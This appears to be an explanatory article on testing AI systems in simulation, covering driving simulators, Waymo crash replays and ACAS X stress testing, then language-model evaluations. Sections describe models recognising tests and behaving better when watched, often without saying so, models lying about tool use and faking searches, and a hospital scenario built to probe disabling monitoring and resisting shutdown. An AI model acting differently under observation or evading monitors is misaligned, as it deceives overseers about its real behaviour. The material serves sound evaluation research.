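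The table may overstate the classifier's contribution. SimFusion's advantage over choosing the simulator at random for each scenario was only 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. For FrenetiX, that implies about 36 failures with random choice, compared with 16 with the detailed simulator alone. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having two simulators, although Sorokin and colleagues attribute it to the classifier.

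SimFusion is a search method, and its results would give a poor estimate of a failure rate. The researchers took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the less detailed simulator and reran them in the more detailed one. In the pedestrian scenario 20% of them failed, and in the lane change 16% did. Such misses are acceptable in a search because it finds plenty of other failures, but an estimate that counted these runs as passes would be too low.

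A tester can estimate a failure rate by running many scenarios in a fast simulator, then correcting for how its results differ from those of a detailed one. Suppose 2% of 100,000 fast runs fail. The tester repeats 1,000 of these scenarios in the detailed simulator and finds that 15 fail only there and five fail only in the fast one. The net difference is 10 in 1,000, or 1 percentage point, so the corrected rate is 3%, with a 95% margin of about 0.9 points. The 1,000 detailed runs alone would give a margin of about 1.1 points, so the 100,000 fast runs add little. The method works well only when the two simulators mostly fail on the same scenarios.

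### An international standard for simulators

ISO/PAS 34506:2026 sets out how to judge whether a simulator for automated driving is trustworthy. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (November 2026), it is the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments. "PAS" stands for "publicly available specification", a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. The scheme has three levels:

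- **Performance** concerns how well the simulator works. Matched runs on a track and in simulation are the natural evidence here.
- **Development process** concerns how the developer builds and maintains the simulator. If an engineer replaces the tyre model in March, a comparison from January no longer describes the current simulator.
- **Usage** concerns what testers do with it. A team may have checked a simulator carefully for cut-ins in daylight, and a colleague may then use it for pedestrians at night.

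ASAM's *The trustworthiness of test environments* explains that ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, already applies to tools that developers use to test safety-critical decisions. To qualify a tool, the developer has to specify what it is for and show that it meets that specification.

The new scheme can support applications under UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving, but it doesn't replace the regulation's requirements. It may need to expand. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a driving-software company that contributed to the scheme, told Highways News that he looks forward to it covering the latest advances in simulation. Generated scenes like Waymo's would be an obvious addition, because a neural network trained on video has no separate tyre model for an engineer to check.

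### When a language model recognises the test

A language model may detect that a simulated situation is artificial and change its behaviour, a fidelity problem that driving software hardly has. Researchers call this detection "evaluation awareness" and measure it in three main ways.

The simplest check is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Needham and colleagues (2025) tried this on nine leading models with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that the best scores in that study were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts. On their own newer collection of 746 transcripts,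 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

These scores depend on details of the method. Li and colleagues found that a set of questions that works well for one model can lower another's score by up to 0.08. The models were also more likely to judge that a transcript came from real use if Claude Opus 4.5 had written the answers, so they were partly judging the style of the answers. A model that recognises a test when asked may not have considered the possibility during the task.

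Another way is to search the model's written reasoning for remarks that it might be in a test, but this misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the share of tests that the model spontaneously mentioned were tests fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, while the share it identified as tests when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. A tester who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was going away. In June 2026 Anthropic likewise described its Claude Mythos 5 model's awareness of being tested as significant and not always verbalised.

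The remaining way to detect whether a model recognises a test is to examine its internal activations, the numbers its network computes as it reads and writes. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a signal that separated test prompts from real ones in all six open models they examined. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the strength of the signal barely predicted which answers did. Such signals also may not show whether a model recognises a test in a particular conversation. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, so they knew when recognition had occurred. No existing method for reading activations could reliably predict the symbol.

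### How recognition biases a failure rate

If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the measured failure rate will be too low. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-32B 55 harmful requests, 500 times each. It refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning mentioned no test, and 79.8% when it wrote that the user might be testing its safety. If complying counts as a failure, the failure rate was 55% over all answers and 65% over answers whose reasoning mentioned no test.

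This is only a correlation, since an especially dangerous request may cause both the suspicion and the refusal. Giving each request equal weight narrows the gap in refusals from 45 points to 35, so part of the gap comes from differences between requests. The researchers also picked the 55 requests that triggered the most awareness, so the bias in a typical test is probably smaller.

Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested are better evidence, but their results conflict. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. But Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Knecht and others in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at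 most small effects on the answers of open models. Li and colleagues point out that awareness can also make a model behave worse in tests, if it thinks that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let a be the share of test conversations that the model recognises, f its failure rate when it doesn't recognise the test, and g its failure rate when it does. Then

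measured failure rate = (1 − a) × f + a × g.

Suppose f is 1% and g is 0.2%. If the model recognises a quarter of the tests, the measured rate is 0.8%. If the next version recognises half of them, the measured rate is 0.6%. The failure rate appears to have fallen by a quarter, although the model behaves the same in real use. Ordinary training can cause this kind of change in recognition. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares two versions of an open model, one of which had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning on the same data. The later version mentioned roughly twice as often that it was being tested.

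The rule of three has the same weakness. After 3,000 independent conversations without a failure, it gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. If the model recognised half of them as tests and never fails when it does so, only 1,500 conversations count and the bound is 0.2%. The problem may be worse than this, because the most dangerous scenarios are often those that look most like tests. Discarding the conversations in which the model mentions a test doesn't solve this, because it removes those scenarios and keeps the conversations in which the model recognised the test without saying so. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

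Testers can make scenarios harder to recognise as tests, for example by building them from recorded use. OpenAI has measured evaluation awareness for this approach. Making the task plausible may be a better place to start than adding realistic detail. In the agent scenarios of *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, recognition depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the setting was. An agent may still become suspicious of a task nobody would ask for, even if its file system is convincing. Testers should also measure how recognisable their scenarios are and publish that figure with the failure rate.

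### Test environments that are not sealed

A supposedly simulated environment may also be connected to the real world. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Testers should therefore block outside connections at the network level, rather than by instructing the model, and check before every series of runs that a request to an outside address fails. Tasks should not contain the names or addresses of real organisations, and someone should monitor outgoing traffic and be able to stop a run. Telling the model that everything is simulated does not protect real systems, and it may increase the danger if the environment is open, because a model that expects no consequences may act more recklessly.

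## Replaying recorded use with a new version

In replay, a tester takes a situation recorded in real use and runs a new version of the system in it. The recordings provide the scenarios and show how often each one occurs, so the tester doesn't have to invent scenarios or guess their frequency. A recording for a self-driving car contains the sensor data and the movements of everyone nearby, while a recording for a language model is a conversation with a user.

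The simplest use of replay is to check a fix. If a car brakes late for a cyclist, the developer can change the software, run it on the recording and see whether it now brakes in time. Waymo keeps a library of such events and tests later software on them.

### Continuing a drive after a human takes over

Waymo also uses replay to find out what its cars would have done without human help. In road tests, a trained operator sits behind the wheel and takes over when a situation looks dangerous. This prevents crashes, but it also hides failures that the software would have had on its own. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, cover 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of them with an operator on board. They simulated what would have followed each takeover:

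1. They give the driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data, and simulate the next few seconds.
2. They check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.
3. If it does, they replace that road user's recorded path with a model of how a person would brake or swerve.
4. If the two still touch, they estimate the severity from the speeds and the angle of impact.

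In simulation, more than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact. The other 27 and the 20 contacts that really happened make 47 events. Two of the real contacts would have been worse without the operator, so the researchers count them by their simulated outcomes, which gives 18 actual and 29 simulated events.

Counting only the real contacts would have given about 3 per million miles instead of nearly 8. It would also have missed all four collisions in which another car tried to pass on the right while the test car was slowing for a right turn. The operator took over each time, but in the simulation the software stayed in control and turned, and the cars collided. Five of the eight most severe events also happened only in simulation, though the researchers expected none of the 47 events to cause severe injuries.

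For these results, Waymo replayed each event with the software that had been driving at the time. Schwall and colleagues explain that a newer version could have given a misleading result, because the developers had already used the same events to improve it. Recorded failures are good for checking that a repair still works, but poor evidence of how the system handles failures its developers haven't seen.

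### When the recording no longer applies

The main problem with replay is that other people in the recording were reacting to what the car actually did. Once the new version acts differently, the recording no longer shows what they would have done.

Schwall and colleagues describe a car that slows for a pedestrian near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed, so the car behind never has to brake. In the replay, the software keeps slowing the car, and the recorded car behind drives through it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

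Replacing the recorded driver with a model of human reactions solves this, but the result then depends on the model. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s, 15 metres apart, and both brake equally hard. The driver behind must react within one second to avoid a collision. Waymo's models produce a single response to each situation, so if the modelled driver reacts in 0.9 seconds, the replay shows no collision. But if 30% of real drivers need more than a second, the chance of a collision is 30%. Schwall and colleagues mention such probabilities as a possible improvement.

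Waymo's correction can remove false alarms, but it can't find collisions that the first replay missed, because it uses the human model only when that replay shows an overlap. For example, an operator might swerve and startle a cyclist into stopping. In the replay, the software drives straight on and the recorded cyclist still stops, so there is no collision. Without the swerve, the cyclist might have continued into the car's path.

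These errors grow with time, because each changed reaction leads to others. Waymo limits them by simulating only a few seconds after each takeover.

### Reconstructing fatal crashes

Replay can also start from crashes between human drivers. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues tested Waymo's software in simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, a city in its service area near Phoenix (*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, 2021). They found 107 such crashes between 2008 and 2017 and could use 72. Some of the others lacked records, and according to Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), the company also excluded crashes that its cars would not face today, such as those outside the operational design domain. An engineering firm that didn't know the purpose of the work reconstructed each crash from police reports, photographs and other evidence.

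The researchers then replaced one driver at a time with the software, which gave 91 simulations. In 52 of them the software replaced the initiator, the driver whose unexpected move led to the crash. In the other 39 it replaced the responder, who had to react to that move.

The researchers timed each simulation so that the two vehicles would meet if neither reacted. Without this adjustment, replacing the human driver with the software would have been a poor test. If the human was doing 65 mph on a 45 mph road, software that obeys the limit would reach a junction 200 metres away three seconds later, after the other car had gone. In the simulations, the other driver never reacted, even if the real one had braked. This avoids having to model human reactions and usually makes the test harder.

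In the initiator's role, the software avoided all 52 crashes. In the responder's role, it avoided 32 of 39 and made four less severe. The other three, in which another vehicle hit its vehicle from behind, were unchanged.

The initiator result mainly shows that, in simulation, the software stops at red lights, gives way and stays in its lane. These abilities matter because people in Chandler died when drivers failed to do these things. But an automated car may also cause kinds of crashes that humans don't, and old police records can't contain those. Even for crashes like the ones in the records, 52 clean runs only put an upper bound of about 6% on the failure rate, by the rule of three.

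The responder result depends more on the details of each reconstruction. In 20 of the 32 avoided crashes, the software didn't need to brake hard or swerve. Scanlon and colleagues suggest that the human drivers may have been distracted, but also that the reconstructions may be inaccurate. The records rarely described the surrounding traffic, so the researchers mostly left it out, which may have given the software a clearer view than the original driver had. They ran each case five times and its outcome never changed, which shows that the simulator is repeatable. However, an error in a reconstruction would affect all five runs.

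### Replaying conversations with a new model

The same difficulty affects conversations. A user's next message responds to what the old model wrote, so if the new model writes something else, the rest of the recording no longer fits. OpenAI's method, which it calls deployment simulation, avoids most of the problem by having the new model write only one reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe it in five steps:

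1. **Sample.** The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, which they call the prefix, and delete the rest.
2. **Regenerate.** The candidate model, which the developer is considering for release, writes the next reply.
3. **Audit.** An automated search looks through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
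4. **Predict.** The researchers fix a grader for each listed kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that the grader flags is the predicted rate after release.
5. **Compare.** After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model.

Because the sample is random, it already follows the exposure distribution of recent use. If the grader flags 3 replies in 100,000, the predicted rate is also 3 in 100,000.

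The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data. The sample leaves out business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and use through OpenAI's API. The predicted rates therefore don't apply to an agent another company has built on the same model.

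The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to be working in the background. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies, so all the rates depend on its judgement.

The researchers registered their first predictions for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The final predictions were therefore blind, but not all were made before the release. For the earlier models, the team made its predictions in retrospect.

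### How accurate the predictions were

The most basic question is whether each kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their method, deployment simulation, with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real conversations that had caused misbehaviour. Both methods cover nine content categories over three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

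This comparison is small, and three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where the prompts produced no failures in any version and so predicted no change. A developer also can't know before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 cases, the score was 20 against 16, although predicting the wrong direction for a tiny change does little harm.

The method also predicts the rates themselves. The correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 predictions, 20 for each of three releases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, the prediction for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or about 6.7.

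The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others, and any method that roughly separates common from rare will produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for deployment simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as GPT-5.2.

Assuming no change turned out to be hard to beat. The researchers scored each prediction by how probable it made the observed number of failures. Deployment simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so the study provides no evidence of an overall gain over using the last version's rates. These are six of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies:

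| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Lying about tools, fabricated facts and calculator hacking largely determined the average. Deployment simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but it also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose. These two results almost cancel out in the scoring, and the error on calculator hacking then makes the average unfavourable to the simulation. Extremism barely affects the average because the score gives most weight to common behaviour. The improvement for extremism was about 70 times smaller than for lying about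 tools. The test therefore provides little evidence about how well the method predicts rare failures.

Deployment simulation was more accurate than the assumption of no change mainly where rates had changed. It had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours the assumption of no change.

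The researchers at first miscopied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was and the simulation look better by comparison. Before they corrected this, deployment simulation had a slightly better average score (p = 0.20). After they also corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts predictions, deployment simulation still predicted the rates better than those prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the results.

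### Where the errors came from

The simulation's worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a developer relying on the simulation would have thought the new model had almost stopped doing this, when it was doing it three times as often.

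To find the cause of such errors, the researchers compared three rates for GPT-5.4:

- **Forecast:** its rate in simulation, on prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations.
- **Rerun:** its rate in simulation, on prefixes from its own real conversations.
- **Observed:** its rate in real use.

The rerun and observed rates involve the same model and the same mix of conversations, so apart from chance, any difference comes from the simulated environment. The forecast and the rerun share a model and an environment, so a difference between them comes from the prefixes. The two parts multiply to give the full error:

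observed/forecast = (observed/rerun) × (rerun/forecast).

The two errors can also cancel. If the forecast rate is 20, the rerun rate is 40 and the observed rate is 20, the forecast matches the observed rate even though it is half the rerun rate and the rerun rate is twice the observed rate.

The environment was the main cause of most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the problem was mostly technical. They had generated the replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, and they have since fixed this. Only forecasts for later models can show how much the fix helps.

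The full split requires conversations with the new model, so it has to wait until after release. But a tester can check the environment earlier by running the current model on its own recorded prefixes and comparing the result with its known rates. For a car, the tester can replay the old software on its own recording and see whether the car follows the same path.

The prefix part of the error arises because people's use of the model changes. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though OpenAI's changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this. The researchers had sampled prefixes from long periods and now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

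Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later ran the audit for unlisted misbehaviour on simulated replies, it found the behaviour, so running it before release would have alerted OpenAI. But this is the audit's only success, and the behaviour is fairly common.

For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kinds of behaviour. The researchers turn this into a bound by assuming that the audit detects any behaviour that appears at least ten times and that there are at most ten new kinds. A behaviour that occurs once in 35,000 conversations would appear about 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. For ten such kinds, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%. The researchers can therefore say with 95% confidence that no new kind occurs more often than once in 35,000 conversations, provided the audit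 is as sensitive as they assume.

### Whether the model recognises the replay

Because the prefixes come from real users, they contain few of the clues that reveal a test. Williams and colleagues measured this by having a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify conversations. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of traditional tests in the study.

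The researchers also searched the model's reasoning for remarks that someone was testing its alignment. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests. The simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one on this measure, on the classification test, and on a third measure, of any reasoning about oversight.

This was an easy case because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model has to continue conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and it may notice the change of style. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are somewhat reassuring. When it continued GPT-5.2's conversations, it mentioned being tested in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in real use. These figures don't include cases where the model recognized a test but didn't mention it in its reasoning.

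### Replaying agents that use tools

Agents are harder to replay, because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and services as they were at the time. Recreating all of this is often impossible, and connecting an unreleased model to live systems instead could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools, as Bloom does, but gave it four kinds of help:

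- the original session, so that an identical command can get the recorded result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a database of tool calls and responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

The test used about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was the candidate, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. Without the extra help, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, the rate was 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

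However, the researchers had improved the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, while also making the judge stricter, and a different judge might still see a difference. A session can also look realistic and still give the wrong failure rate. A more useful result is that when GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions, it misbehaved at rates similar to the real ones, which OpenAI describes as just about within the error bars. The researchers only used sessions for which they had a complete copy of the code.

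The recording can become outdated here too, because its results help only while the new model issues similar commands. If the old model read a file and the new one deletes it, the recording has no result for the deletion, so the simulator has to infer or invent one.

### Replay with public conversations

Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's recordings, so Williams and colleagues repeated the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published. The team used 100,000 of these conversations to test GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

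Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. In a companion post, OpenAI says the predictions are worst for technical and agentic misbehaviour, because people's use has changed most in these areas since WildChat was collected.

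Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. An outside group could use this method to compare models from several companies. But the researchers could check their predictions only against traffic from OpenAI's models, and WildChat may suit those models better because it consists of conversations with older OpenAI models.

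### Failures too rare to appear in a replay

Replay can find only failures that the sampled situations trigger. If a new model comes with a new tool, the old conversations don't show what users will ask it to do with that tool, and sampling more of them wouldn't help.

Among failures that the old conversations could trigger, the sample size limits how rare a failure can be measured. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Even at that frequency, it would take about 19 million replies to find the 96 cases needed to estimate the rate to within 20%. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for this in the estimate, but they haven't yet tried it.

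A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million. If it appears once, the estimated rate would be one in a million, which is ten times too high.

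## Searching for failures

A search uses the results of earlier simulated runs to choose what to run next, so it may find a failure that random sampling would almost certainly miss. Most searches score how close each run came to failure and use an algorithm to change the scenario so that later runs come closer.

For a cut-in, the score could be the smallest gap between the two cars. Suppose the other car cuts in 40 metres ahead and the smallest gap is 14 metres. The algorithm shortens the starting distance to 30 metres, which reduces the smallest gap to 9 metres, so it keeps the change. It then slows the other car, which reduces the gap to 4 metres, and keeps that change too. Moving the cut-in to a bend increases the gap to 6 metres, so the algorithm undoes this change and tries another. A tester sampling at random would have recorded these four runs only as passes, without using the gaps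 to choose the next run.

Many search programs use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a set of dangerous scenarios and combines them in pairs, for example by taking the short gap from one and the speed difference from another. Li and colleagues point out in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that this is a heuristic and that the combination may be less dangerous than either original.

Distance alone can be a misleading score because a one-metre gap is normal in a traffic jam. Testers therefore often use the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A 10-metre gap leaves ten seconds if it is closing at 1 m/s and one second if it is closing at 10 m/s.

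### Adaptive stress testing

A search that only tries to make things worse tends to end in situations that would hardly ever happen. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe a method that instead looks for the most likely route to a failure. They developed it to test ACAS X, which warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. The American aviation regulator was developing ACAS X to replace an older system, TCAS. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

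The method treats the search as a sequence of decisions:

1. The simulator draws starting positions and speeds that are likely to lead to a near collision. These stay fixed during the search.
2. For each second of flight, the search program picks a random seed, a number that determines which manoeuvres the simulator draws for the pilots.
3. The simulator moves the aircraft forward by one second. If ACAS X has issued an instruction, the simulated pilots follow it after a delay of a few seconds.
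4. The simulator reports how likely the manoeuvres were, how close the aircraft are and whether a near collision has occurred.
5. The encounter ends at a near collision or after 50 steps. The program adds up the rewards and uses the total to choose seeds for the next run.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that seeds are convenient because the program doesn't have to control every part of a complicated simulator explicitly. Seeds also work when testers can't read the internal state of the system under test. The program returns to an earlier moment by repeating the same seeds from the start.

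The reward has three cases:

- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the encounter ends in a near collision
- −d, if it ends without one, where d is the distance at the closest point
- log p(x | s), at every step before the end, where p(x | s) is the likelihood of the manoeuvres x in situation s.

Adding the logarithms of the likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so the sum is highest for the most likely sequence of manoeuvres. The bonus must be large enough that any near collision scores higher than any miss.

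Suppose the bonus is 1,000. In the first encounter, the aircraft make ordinary manoeuvres and end 700 feet apart. The logarithms add up to −20, so the total is −700 − 20 = −720. The second encounter ends in a near collision after a series of violent dives, and its total is 1,000 − 60 = 940. The third ends in a near collision after fairly ordinary turns. Its total is 1,000 − 35 = 965, so the program ranks it highest.

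Without the likelihood term, the two near collisions would have the same reward, and the program could stop after finding the violent dives. Lee and colleagues include the term because almost any system fails in hostile enough surroundings. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into another car's lane at the last moment.

To choose the seeds, the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in game-playing programs. It stores the openings it has tried as a tree, and at each branch it picks the seed x with the highest value of

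Q(s, x) + c √(ln N(s) / N(s, x)).

Q is the average total reward after choosing that seed, N(s) is how often the program has reached this branch, N(s, x) is how often it chose the seed there, and c is a constant. The first term is larger for openings that have led to high rewards, and the second is larger for those the program has rarely tried. The program occasionally adds a new seed, and it completes the encounter at random once it passes the edge of the tree.

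### What the search found in ACAS X

The program found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, using 2,000 iterations for each. Lee and colleagues also ran plain random sampling for the same computing time, and it found none. With three aircraft, the program found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters.

Some of the three-aircraft cases revealed a fault in how the aircraft coordinate. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs and the other descends. In rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting messages, and the system instructed them all to fly at the same vertical rate, so they drew closer without separating in height. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

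Other cases probably matter less. In some, a pilot flying level suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft just before passing it. The researchers think this is even rarer than their model implies, because the simulator leaves out the earlier alerts that would have warned the pilot. The likelihood term is only as accurate as the model of pilots' behaviour. The term also ignores how likely the starting positions are, and in one encounter the researchers couldn't say how the aircraft might have reached those positions. The simulated sensors had no noise, so the search couldn't find a failure caused by a bad measurement.

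### Fuzzing, Bayesian optimisation and learned adversaries

Fuzzing, which comes from software testing, makes many random changes to an input and usually keeps those that lead to new or worse behaviour. It suits simulations that take little compute and scenarios with many separate options, such as the type of vehicle or the weather, and it doesn't require a model of how likely each change is. AutoFuzz, one of the methods that Song and colleagues reviewed with practitioners at a carmaker, uses the simulator's rules to generate valid scenarios and a neural network to pick those likely to cause new kinds of traffic violation. The practitioners found it promising, but many of their scenarios were recordings that their tools couldn't freely modify.

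Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulations with few parameters. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, then uses the model to estimate the score of any untried scenario and the uncertainty of that estimate. For the next run, it picks a scenario with a bad estimated score or large uncertainty. If each run takes ten minutes, this can save days of computing on a cut-in with three parameters. With hundreds of parameters, it usually takes too many runs for the estimates to become useful.

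A learned adversary is a neural network that controls another road user and learns, by trial and error, to make the system under test fail. It suits scenarios in which a road user has to act at every moment, because these have too many parameters to search one by one. Song and colleagues describe a simulated pedestrian that earns rewards for colliding with the car and learns which way to walk and how fast. Training takes many runs, and such an adversary may learn to cause crashes that no driver could avoid. The practitioners saw a use for the simulated pedestrian but were more doubtful about two methods that train a program to make the car break specified requirements, because the resulting scenarios could be unrealistic.

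### Starting from near misses

A simulated drive that ends safely may contain a moment when a crash was close. Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, present Foresee, a tool that finds such moments and runs variations of them. They tested two driving systems, InterFuser and Transfuser, on 120 routes in a simulator, leaving out routes on which the system already failed. For each safe drive, Foresee does the following:

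1. It finds the moments when another road user came close, and checks whether the paths crossed or would have crossed if the car had moved slightly differently.
2. It ranks these moments by risk and takes up to four.
3. It cuts out a short clip around each one. The best results came from clips of ten seconds.
4. It runs four variants of each clip, in which it replaces the nearest vehicle with another model or changes its steering.

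Naziri and colleagues compared Foresee with choosing the moments at random and with SelfOracle, an earlier failure predictor that flags unfamiliar camera images. The table gives the average number of collisions over three repetitions:

| System under test | Random moments | SelfOracle | Foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 33 | 65 | 94 |
| Transfuser | 21 | 23 | 28 |
| Both | 53 | 88 | 122 |

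Overall, Foresee found 128.70% more collisions than random choice and 38.09% more than SelfOracle. Most of this gain comes from InterFuser. For Transfuser, the advantage over random choice was reportedly very small. The random method also cut out clips and varied them, so the comparison shows the value of choosing the right moments but gives little evidence of how Foresee compares with sampling ordinary traffic.

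The researchers also tried variants around every second of InterFuser's drives, which produced 233 collisions in 66.5 hours. Foresee found 40% as many collisions (94) in about a tenth of the time (6.4 hours).

Foresee exposed 30 failures in Apollo, a driving system built for industrial use, and 21 of them were collisions with fixed objects. When a nearby vehicle moved into its lane, Apollo swerved sharply and began to wobble, and it sometimes drifted off the road into a wall or pole.

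Some of the collisions may be less informative. Naziri and colleagues describe the changes as small, but the tool picks the other vehicle's steering angle at random from the whole range the simulator accepts. A car that suddenly turns as sharply as it can into the next lane could hit even a very good driver.

### Automated auditors for language models

For a language model, the equivalent of a learned adversary is another language model that looks for ways to make it misbehave. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) presents an open tool for this. Whereas Bloom measures one chosen behaviour, Petri explores many, in four steps:

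1. **Instruction.** A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language. In one example, a hospital asks a model to review a patient's case. The files include a memo saying that administrators shut down systems that favour expensive treatments, and a settings file that can turn this monitoring off.
2. **Setup.** A language model called the auditor writes the instructions, tools and files that the model under test will see.
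3. **Conversation.** The auditor plays the user and the tools, and adapts to what the model does. It can also write the start of the model's reply, or return to an earlier point and try a different message.
4. **Scoring.** Another language model, the judge, scores the conversation on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user or trying to avoid being shut down. Researchers then read the most interesting conversations.

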